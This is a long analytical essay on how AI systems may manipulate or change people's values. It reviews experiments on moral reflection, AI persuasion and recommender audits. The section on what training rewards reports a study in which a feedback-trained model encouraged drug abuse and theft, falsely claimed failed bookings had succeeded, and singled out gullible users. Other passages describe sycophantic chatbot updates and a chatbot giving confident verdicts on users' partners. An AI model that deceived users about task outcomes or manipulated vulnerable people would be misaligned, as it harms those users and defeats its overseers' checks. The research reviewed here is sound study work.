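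Another reply is to look for signs that others can check. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) breaks manipulation down into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Researchers can study incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what and asking whether the system could raise its score by changing the person. This requires no view about what the person should want, whereas judging whether a change has harmed her requires some idea of what is good for her.

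Covertness is useful evidence of manipulation but a poor way to define it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that more covert influence is, on average, more manipulative, but warns that relying on covertness can backfire. A surprise party requires secrecy without being manipulative, and a casino can manipulate people while being open about wanting them to gamble.

People's opinions of a system are also weak evidence of how much it influences them, so a company that tracks only satisfaction scores could miss that influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI system that used personal context changed people's decisions without detectably changing how they evaluated it, although they did report feeling more influenced.

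A regulator might therefore check whether the system discloses what it is doing and whether the person can refuse or reverse the effect. These conditions resemble Ammann's criteria but are easier to check.

### A teacher and a flattering chatbot

Suppose a woman teaches eight-year-olds, and a chatbot praises whatever its adult users write. The chatbot's makers want it to pass an inspection.

| Mark | Teacher | Chatbot |
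|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Partial, because the children couldn't follow many of her reasons | A notice says that it tends to be generous with praise |
| Reversibility | Poor, because a child who has learned to read can't easily look at a word without reading it | Users can delete their history and ask someone else's opinion |
| Ability to refuse | Poor, because the children have to be there | Nobody has to use it, and a setting turns the praise off |

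The chatbot does better on all three marks, but most people would worry more about the chatbot.

The teacher changes her pupils on purpose, because she wants them to enjoy books, take turns and feel bad about bullying. Kanwal and Tran note that Aristotle thought moral education should shape desires through habit, and that democratic theorists consider developing fairness and tolerance part of an institution's job. A defender of the marks could sensibly reply that they apply only to adults and that parents can refuse for a child, but that leaves open what the teacher may do once the parents have agreed.

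The role-based approach gives more guidance. Teachers have training, a curriculum, colleagues who can object, and rules about what they may not do. But respectable teachers once followed the norms of their role when they made left-handed children write with their right hands. To say that those norms were bad, we need some idea of what was good for the children. We could ask whether the children were grateful later, but the teaching may have caused their gratitude, just as the assistant's actions caused Alice's approval.

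The first problem with the chatbot's notice is that it is too general. A user who knows that the chatbot is generous with praise still can't tell whether its praise for today's story matches its assessment of the work. A better rule would require the two to match. Developers could test this by submitting the same story several times, sometimes as the user's own and sometimes as a stranger's, and comparing the replies. This counts in favor of the view, because the test doesn't depend on whether the user has the right attitude to praise.

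The rule is less useful when the chatbot says only true things and flatters by choosing among them. It might mention a story's two good sentences and say nothing about its dull ending. A kind teacher does the same for a nervous pupil, hoping the child will keep writing and improve. Looking at incentives helps a little, since the chatbot's training may reward it for bringing users back, but a teacher also benefits when parents are pleased. A grieving widower who has written his first poem may want only encouragement, while a novelist about to send off a manuscript may want to hear about every fault. The same reply could help one and mislead the other, and the chatbot can't tell which without knowing what each wants from it.

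The ability to leave also protects people less than it seems to. The novelist can turn off the praise whenever she likes, but after a year of it she may no longer want to. Bob could likewise have asked the system to stop showing him conspiracy theories, but he had come to enjoy them. To guard against this, a system could ask people how they want it to treat them before it has had much effect on them, and remind them of their answers later. If it held them to those answers, it would enforce their earlier meta-preferences and risk lock-in. If it only reminded them, it would still have to choose when to do so and what to say.

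## Whether second thoughts and reflection settle anywhere

Reminding someone what she once said about how she wanted to be treated helps only if her answer reflected a stable preference. An assistant can reasonably rely on an answer she would repeat next week, but not on one she would have reversed had the questions come in a different order.

The views that rely on meta-preferences and on reflection make little sense if people's endorsements and considered conclusions shift more easily than the preferences they are supposed to correct. A good argument should be able to change these endorsements and conclusions. The worry is that they also change for reasons the person herself would dismiss, such as a trick or the order in which she heard two stories. Psychologists and economists have tested this, mostly with moral and political opinions and small gambles.

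### Defending answers they never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to fill in a survey on a clipboard. About half rated their agreement with 12 general moral principles, and the others with 12 statements about current issues in Swedish politics. When they turned the page, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions underneath, so someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

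Participants noticed only 47% of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers then judged what participants had argued in their explanations. Counting only unanimous judgments, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of at least one of their own answers. Participants were better at noticing reversals of strongly held views, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when they had chosen the end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at noticing reversals.

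General principles were not reliably steadier than opinions about the news. Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues. Politically active participants were better at noticing reversed issues, but not reversed principles.

It isn't clear how much of this is about values. Missing a reversal could be a failure of attention or memory, and people can argue well for a view they don't hold, as school debaters do. Hall and colleagues also explained the trick straight away, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's opinion had really changed.

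*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports a later experiment in which a tablet moved two of each participant's answers across the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants only had to confirm the answers on the screen, while others also had to give reasons for them. Everyone could press a button to correct an answer. Participants rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later, before the experimenters explained the changes. The first experiment had 140 participants, recruited on a Swedish university campus, and a repeat had 232.

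In both experiments, participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. The table gives the share of answers that ended up on the opposite side of the midpoint from the participant's original view.

| | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
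| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The top row exaggerates the effect somewhat, because people were more likely to accept a false answer on issues where they were less confident. A fairer comparison also includes the altered answers that people corrected, since the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. In the first experiment, people had switched sides a week later on about 26% of all altered answers, compared with 12% of unaltered ones. In the second, the figures were about 27% and 17%. So the trick reversed perhaps one opinion in ten for at least a week, which is still a lot for a few minutes with a tablet and no argument from anyone else.

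The effect of giving reasons matters more for the reflection view. Among the altered answers that people accepted as their own, those who explained the position shifted about 10 points further on the scale than those who only confirmed it. Strandberg and colleagues conclude that people persuade themselves by inventing arguments. That would undermine the hope that thinking through a view will expose a mistake about it. But across all the altered answers, accepted or not, giving reasons added only about 3 points, which could easily be chance. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer also didn't shift noticeably more.

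The second experiment also included three puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. People who did well on them were more likely to notice the alterations, but they showed no clear sign of shifting less after missing an alteration. Political involvement didn't help people notice the alterations.

Changes like these don't always last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, studied the same kind of trick with choices between faces. According to Strandberg and colleagues, the resulting change in preference had disappeared after a week. Changes in views about schools and health care may last longer because people can give reasons for those views, but have few to give for preferring a stranger's face.

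The political opinions barely moved on average when nobody interfered. But people seem to learn their own opinions partly from the record of what they said, which is a problem for the suggestion that a recommender should tell users what it has inferred about their tastes. If it wrongly told a man that he disliked musicals and he believed it, he might come to dislike them.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

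A defender of reflection could reply that people stopped in a park hadn't reflected. Professional philosophers are a better test, because they are used to asking whether a judgement depends on how the case is worded. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

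The participants rated two versions of the trolley problem on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one version, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a track where it kills one person. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing a man into the boxcar's path or dropping him through a trapdoor. People who read the diverting case first rated it 3.2 on average, while those who had just read about pushing or dropping someone rated it 4.2.

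The order of the cases also affected whether people thought the two actions were equally bad. When the diverting case came first, 24% gave it the same rating as pushing, compared with 45% when it came second. When diverting was compared with dropping, the figures were 46% and 70%. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether such cases are equivalent, so an expert would hope to have settled roughly this question.

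In another pair of questions, participants chose between a safe programme and a risky one in a disaster. For example, the safe programme would certainly save 200 of 800 people, and the risky one had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Participants were much more likely to choose the risky programme when the same results were described as deaths rather than as lives saved. Among philosophers, 79% chose it with the first wording and 32% with the second. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

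The experimenters asked half of the participants to reflect by thinking of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case instead of 49. The effects of order and wording were no smaller for them, and no smaller for philosophers than for everyone else. The sample was large enough that even a modest reduction would probably have shown up. Order also affected philosophers who specialised in ethics and those who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems.

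The wish to be consistent may be part of the cause. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a boxcar may feel she should be stricter about diverting it too. In the disaster questions, people's second answers were always closer to an even split than first answers to the same wording, as if some people were sticking with the choice they had just made. If that is right, making people more consistent won't remove the effect of which question came first, and could preserve it.

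The obvious weakness is that 98 seconds isn't much time to reflect. Coherent extrapolated volition and similar proposals are about what people would want with far more time and knowledge, and the experiment can't rule out that people would eventually agree under those conditions. It also compared different people who saw the cases in different orders, so we don't know how many individuals would have changed their verdict. Perhaps the wording gave people a good reason to answer differently, since "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because experts on framing would know that the numbers were meant to be exact.

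Principles might be steadier than verdicts about cases, but the evidence is mixed. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Depending on the order, 62% or 46% of the philosophers accepted it. In the 2015 study the difference had disappeared, with figures of 59% and 62%.

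But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that the examples influenced another principle. Among philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said that it was morally better to harm someone face to face than impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. A philosopher who used this principle to correct her verdicts would be relying on a view that those cases had helped to produce.

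### When people see their own inconsistencies

Economists have also shown participants that their answers conflict, which the experiments described so far did not do. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They then showed the students where their choices broke the rules of expected-utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. They divided each conflict into steps small enough for the rule to seem obvious, and let the students change their answers.

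On average, the new choices fitted almost all of the rules better than the old ones did. The exception involved regret, or what a later version by Benjamin and colleagues calls "a counterfactual reference point", a comparison with what might have happened instead. This exception shows that people don't treat every departure from a textbook rule as a mistake. Someone might reasonably mind losing a gamble more because she had turned down a safe alternative.

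The method treats the revised choices as better evidence of what the students preferred. That is plausible when someone has overlooked something simple, but a student might also change an answer because an economist has shown her a rule and she assumes she is supposed to follow it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, guarded against this by first asking people which rules they wanted to follow. Their main results come from 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, who chose between gambles with prizes of up to $30. Under one rule, anyone who chose A over B and B over C would also choose A over C. Participants could have the rule applied to the choice between A and C or make that choice themselves. Any of these decisions could determine their payment, so applying a rule could cost them money.

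This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring a meta-preference, because a person who adopts the rule is saying how she wants her preferences to fit together. On average, about 85% of participants adopted each of six standard rules. Only about 10% adopted the opposite rules, such as choosing C over A in the example above, so participants weren't just accepting whatever rule they saw on the screen.

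Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, which the experimenters had picked because people often break the rules on them. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who hadn't broke it 24% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that wanting to follow a rule helped people follow it.

In the last part of the study, participants saw each rule next to their own choices that had broken it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything alone, and the wording didn't favour any option. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up only the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%.

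This result gives some support to defenders of meta-preferences. When participants gave up just one side of the conflict, they decided for themselves which to keep, and nearly four times in five they kept the rule and gave up the lower-level choice. This also fits Ashton and Franklin's guess that meta-preferences are harder to change than ordinary preferences.

The cases where people changed nothing are harder to interpret. Perhaps some participants were tired, or liked the rule in general and thought this case was an exception. They could have dropped the rule if they no longer wanted it every time, but they may not have thought a small exception was worth the trouble. Some may have wanted both the rule and the choice that conflicted with it. An AI system that resolved every such conflict in favour of the rule would override more than a third of these decisions.

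The appeal of the rules also matters. Participants who had adopted one of the opposite rules were more willing to give it up when they saw what it did, so they weren't just favoring whichever preference was more general. Rules about gambles evoke little of the shame and loyalty that made Huckleberry Finn disapprove of his own sympathy. A person torn between her church's teaching and her love for someone might not behave like a student reconsidering a bet.

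In Nielsen and Rehbeck's shorter online experiment with 500 people, those who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to bring their choices into line with the rule. People who revised their choices this way did so very quickly, which might mean they felt strongly about the rule but doesn't look much like careful deliberation. The laboratory session lasted about an hour, so we don't know whether people would have kept their revised choices a week later.

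### Repeated revision in language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can go through many more rounds of revision than people in a laboratory. The results are evidence about models, not people, because a model's stated values come largely from training and nobody knows whether its revisions resemble human reflection in any useful way. Still, the results show that some patterns people take as signs of settled values can occur without each other.

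In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models the means to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, wrote a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Stroganov assigned no goal in some runs and asked the model to make itself happier or better in others. Each model had nine runs, for a total of 54, and a run normally lasted at most 20 rounds.

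Whether a model finished depended more on the model than on its goal. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude finished in every run. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, finished in 11% of its runs. Stroganov extended one of its unfinished runs to 101 rounds, and it kept adding material on topics such as calming people in a crisis.

The central values in the prompts, including honesty, clarity and curiosity, stayed much the same even in the longest run, although their wording changed. So GPT-4o's stated values could be stable while it went on revising, and a model that stopped after two rounds hadn't necessarily found anything better. This supports Armstrong's complaint that the wish to stop is little evidence of the quality of the result. It also suggests that someone who never stops reconsidering may still have quite settled values.

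The stability is less impressive than it first appears because each model was revising its own work and nobody was arguing for different values. Stroganov also measured what the prompts contained, and a model with a prompt about honesty can still be dishonest.

Repetition alone may produce stability. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that performance levelled off when they repeatedly told models to correct their answers morally. They attribute this to the instruction activating the same moral concepts each time until the effect stabilises. If so, the models settle partly because the instruction stays the same, and a different instruction might have settled them somewhere else.

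*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that when two models debating a dispute agreed about who was to blame, they also cited more similar values, sharing about three out of five. They may have agreed because they came to weigh the same values, or they may have picked values to suit a verdict they had already accepted. *Incoherent by Design* (2026) tested whether models reason consistently across schools of ethics, and found that they contradicted themselves at rates from almost zero to 78%, depending on the model.

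### An experiment on meta-preferences

We know a fair amount about first-order attitudes from experiments on people. People's political opinions are mostly stable from week to week, but giving people false information about what they said can reverse some of those opinions. Their verdicts on difficult moral cases depend on order and wording, and a minute or two of extra thought doesn't reduce these effects. They often change a choice when someone shows them that it breaks a simple rule.

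We know much less about meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own wants. They differ from moral principles, because someone can believe that killing is wrong without having any view about her own wants. They also differ from confidence, because the unhappy smoker may be certain that she wants a cigarette while wishing she didn't. Hall and colleagues suggest that people might also accept reversed versions of their judgements about their own attitudes, but they didn't test this. Only Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people directly how they wanted their preferences to work, and they studied gambling for small sums.

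A better experiment would measure endorsements before and after reflection and assign similar people to different paths of reflection. Suppose 400 people who enjoy meat rate how they feel about enjoying it, from −10 (I wish I didn't) to 10 (I want to keep this taste). Half average 4 and the other half average −4. The experimenters divide each half at random between two weekends of honest discussion. Path A starts with conditions on farms and the case for animal rights. Path B starts with farmers, family cooking and the case for eating meat.

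The table below shows three ways reflection might turn out. The last two columns give the distance between people with different starting points, which is 8 at the beginning, and the distance between people on different paths, which is 0 at the beginning.

| Possible result | Began at 4 (path A, path B) | Began at −4 (path A, path B) | Distance due to start | Distance due to path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
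| Nobody changes | 4, 4 | −4, −4 | 8 | 0 |
| People converge | −1, −1 | −3, −3 | 2 | 0 |
| The path decides | −3, 3 | −4, 2 | 1 | 6 |

The first result would suggest that endorsements are steady, which would support the view that meta-preferences should decide but give little reason to wait for reflection. The second would encourage defenders of reflection, though they would still have to show that people had converged on something worth wanting. In the third, whoever chose the weekend would have largely determined which values people ended up with.

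The experimenters should also record which real meals participants choose, to find out whether their endorsements are steadier than their tastes. They would need a control group that only answers the questions twice, because some answers change for no obvious reason. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, 12% to 17% of the unaltered answers crossed the midpoint within a week. The experimenters should also track each participant, because averages could hide people moving in opposite directions, and test everyone again some months later.

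Deliberative polls already do part of this. They give a sample of citizens balanced information and access to experts, have them discuss an issue, and ask them the same questions before and after. But they usually give everyone roughly the same programme, so if opinions move we can't tell whether a different, equally fair programme would have moved them the other way. They also tend to ask about policies, not about which preferences people want to have.

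A defender of reflection could object that the groups in the meat experiment differed only because each had heard half of the case. The experimenters could test this by swapping the groups for a second weekend, so that everybody heard the same facts and arguments but in a different order. If the difference then disappeared, missing information would explain the first weekend's result. If most of it remained, the order alone would be influencing which tastes people wanted to have, and an AI system that guided their reflection would have to choose an order.

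## How far AI systems change what people value

The more easily an AI system can change what people value, the more it matters which arguments it presents first. Researchers have measured the effects of AI influence a good deal since 2024, but mostly on things that are easier to measure than values.

Suppose Alice spends an evening discussing fast food with her AI assistant. The conversation could change a belief (she now thinks burgers contain less salt than she had thought), an attitude (she opposes a tax on them), her behaviour (she orders one), a value (she cares less about her health), or her endorsement of that value (she no longer wishes she cared more about her health). If she orders the burger only because of what she learned about salt, her values may not have changed.

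### Beliefs and political opinions

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can change a belief for months comes from a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. In the study, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed the theory over three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model instructed to argue against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. A 2026 preprint by Costello and colleagues reported that models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

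A man who stops believing that the moon landing was faked may have wanted the truth all along. The 2024 study didn't measure meta-preferences, but most people would probably welcome such a correction.

Political opinions are closer to values. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them of it, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

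On average, the models moved people 9.4 points towards the position they argued for. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them nearly 12 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would have moved people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

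In these experiments, giving a model personal information about each listener added less than half a point on average, although many people worry that AI systems will persuade by tailoring arguments to each person. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on persuasion did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

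This suggests that the models mostly changed what people believed about the policies, not what they wanted from them. For example, someone who has always cared about hospital waiting times may support a reform after hearing that it would shorten them. But the evidence is indirect. Moral reframing works with the values a listener already has, so its poor performance doesn't show how hard those values would be to change. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured only agreement with political statements, not meta-preferences.

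Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but telling the most persuasive models to use facts made them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The models seem to have made more mistakes because they were making more claims, not because falsehoods persuade better. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive.

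### Against debaters and canvassers

A good human speaker might also move someone 10 points in nine minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares several leading models with people across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

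The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the issues, were each paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | Points by which AI did better |
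|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The models' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters slowed the models down and shortened their messages to match the debaters, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The slower models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well across the kinds of persuader.

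Defenders of idealised reflection want people to have more information, but participants were bad at judging the information they got. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Participants may also have had less chance to think of objections to long, fast replies. Someone who changes her mind because arguments arrive faster than she can assess them has received information without reflecting much on it, and she might not endorse the change if she saw how it had happened. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they had learned and how well they felt understood, but did not measure meta-preferences.

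### Giving money away

The fourth experiment measured behaviour, comparing Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children over seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and about 21 pence more after talking to Claude. Claude persuaded slightly more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

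A donation is better evidence than an opinion because it costs the donor money, but it still doesn't show a change in values. Claude's instructions were to explain what small donations achieve, so some participants may always have wanted to help children and learned only that a few pence would help. Others may have felt awkward about refusing. The researchers measured support for the charity before the conversation, but not whether people wanted to be more generous, so the results can't separate participants who had long wished to give more from those who felt pressed into it.

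A change in opinion doesn't reliably lead to a change in behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which effects on opinions and effects on behaviour were unrelated, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. We therefore can't infer from studies of opinions how much AI systems change what people do.

### What is left months later

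A lasting effect on opinions would be better evidence of a change in values than a brief one, though a false belief can last too. The follow-up results differ considerably.

| Outcome | Soon after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory (2024) | About 20% lower | About the same after two months |
| Political opinion (2025) | Full effect of GPT-4o | 36% to 42% of it after one month |
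| Political opinion (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Donation from a £1 bonus (2026) | About 21 pence more | No detectable effect after about four and a half months |

The effect on conspiracy beliefs may have lasted because the model answered the specific evidence each believer gave. Someone who has learned why the flag on the moon seems to wave has little reason to forget the explanation, whereas newspapers, friends and late trains can keep changing a person's view of rail fares. This is only a guess, because the studies used different people, models and questions.

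The political results suggest that the fading slows down. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14%. The 60% and 14% figures come from different studies, though, and the 14% is uncertain because the true effect at that point could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The researchers also had not registered the follow-up in advance. They found that the AI models' effect faded proportionally no more than that of the human persuaders, which fell from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

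### What training rewards

In these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade, whereas Alice's assistant had only an incentive to influence her. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn manipulation from an incentive like that.

Researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist to support habits such as drug abuse or theft, and rated it highly if it did. In another, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking system failed in a way they couldn't see. The model learned to encourage the harmful habits. It also learned to claim that failed bookings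 had succeeded, or to suggest that the weather at the destination made the trip a bad idea.

Not all users would reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so the researchers also tried a population in which only 2% did. The model learned to recognise those users from what they said about themselves, encouraged their habits, and gave everyone else sensible advice. A check of a few dozen conversations could easily have missed this behaviour.

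The usual safeguards did not work well. Mixing safety examples into the training raised the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed nothing unusual. When Williams and colleagues let the trained model reason privately, it mostly justified whatever its training had rewarded.

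The experiment shows what this kind of training can teach a model, but it doesn't measure how much the model would change a person. The users were simulated, and the researchers had written gullibility into some of their descriptions, which made gullible users easier for the model to identify than gullible people would be. The users also had no meta-preferences to measure, so we can't tell whether someone who wanted to quit drugs would have lost that wish or only acted against it.

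A milder version of the problem reached the public in an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. The company said it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI didn't report that the model had picked out vulnerable users.

Anthropic's researchers later tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change how often the assistant took over. That is better than Williams and colleagues' result suggested, but it also means that the scoring did little to discourage the behaviour.

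### Engagement and stated preferences

Recommender systems have had incentives like these for longer. In an audit of Twitter in early 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what users engage with and what they say they want. They showed users the posts Twitter's ranking had chosen for them and the posts they would have seen in date order, and asked about each one. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose. The ranking favoured posts that were angry or hostile to the other political side, and users said those posts made them feel worse about that side.

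Users' clicks can therefore differ from their stated preferences in a real product, just as the smoker's purchases differ from her wishes. But when a user says whether she wants to see a post, she is still expressing a first-order preference. She might dislike a post and still think she ought to read the other side more often. When Milli and colleagues simulated ranking by stated preferences, angry posts became less common, but so did posts from the other side. A user who wants to be open-minded might reject both rankings. The audit also compared two selections of posts at a single point in time, so it can't show whether months of angry posts changed anyone's values.

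### Asking a chatbot who is right

People who talk to chatbots at home choose their own topics, and they often ask outright for a judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, other versions of Claude read and rated the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries.

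One of Anthropic's ratings of Claude conversations was for "value judgment distortion potential", meaning that a user hands moral judgements over to the AI. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 70 conversations are mild cases, where the user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on what matters. About 1 in 210 are moderate, where the user regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong, and about 1 in 2,100 are severe, where the user says something like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

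Together, these make up about 2% of conversations. The cases surely aren't spread evenly, but if they were, someone who had one conversation a day would have about two moderate or severe ones a year. About 40% of the conversations concerned software, where all such problems were rare. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached the moderate or severe level, counting distorted beliefs and delegated actions as well as value judgements.

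In the typical case, users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave confident verdicts, called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and sometimes told the user to leave. In nearly all the moderate and severe cases, the user had asked for the verdict, and few users argued with it. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgement, and that Claude went along with this instead of helping them work out their own views.

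The automated ratings are rough. They came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a one-level error could turn a mild case into a moderate one. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the summaries sometimes misrepresented the conversations.

### How users rated those conversations

A separate set of more than 500,000 conversations included users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. This pattern worried Williams and colleagues, since training on these ratings would reward such conversations.

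However, users gave lower ratings than usual when they seemed to have acted on Claude's words against their own values, or to have made a judgement that wasn't really theirs. Some immediately regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and a typical complaint was "It wasn't me." Users who had come to believe something false still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

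The low ratings are a reason not to treat immediate approval as endorsement, but they are low partly because the researchers identified many of the harmful cases by looking for regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. In the main sample, the researchers found no clear case of someone adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own. People whose values had really changed would have had no reason to complain, so looking for regret could not have identified them.

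Sharma and colleagues did not measure meta-preferences, and they acknowledge that conversations usually don't reveal people's values. This makes it harder to interpret "handing over" a decision. A woman who asks "am I wrong?" may want someone to decide for her, or she may know that she is too quick to blame others and want a second opinion. In the second case, she is acting on a meta-preference. The researchers accept that deferring to someone isn't necessarily harmful, and that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

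The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have come to trust Claude more, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models make fewer simple errors, complaints about those errors also take up less of the sample. It isn't clear which explanation is right.

### Fading effects, or small ones that add up

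The experiments on persuasion give good reasons not to worry much about a single conversation, and their results don't suggest that a model can talk someone out of her deepest commitments in an evening. One strong effect had mostly faded ten months later. The participants were paid to talk about politics for 15 minutes, which few people choose to do with a chatbot. Outside an experiment, they would also hear from the other side, and the effects of two persuaders arguing for opposite positions may roughly cancel out.

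But people talk to AI systems repeatedly. Suppose Alice's assistant argues for the same view once a month, and each conversation moves her 13 points, 2 of which last. If the lasting parts add up, the lasting shift after a year is 24 points. If each conversation only restores what had faded since the previous one, the lasting shift is still 2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research, so either could be right.

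A change in behaviour can also strengthen an AI system's effect on what people value. Franklin and colleagues point out that people often act first and acquire the matching preference afterwards. Someone who gives away part of a bonus might begin to think of herself as generous, and give again. The follow-up on donations found no sign of this, but one gift of less than a pound is a weak test. A stronger test would follow someone who let a chatbot write her messages to her sister for a year.

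None of the persuasion experiments would detect the influence of an assistant that agrees with everyone, because they measured movement towards a position the researchers had chosen. Such an assistant pushes people in different directions, so the average needn't move, or it may keep each person where she is. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which people who had talked to a flattering model became less willing to make up after a quarrel. If someone would have seen her own part in the quarrel after a few days, but her assistant's agreement prevented it, the assistant blocked a change she might have welcomed. Over several years, this could amount to lock-in.

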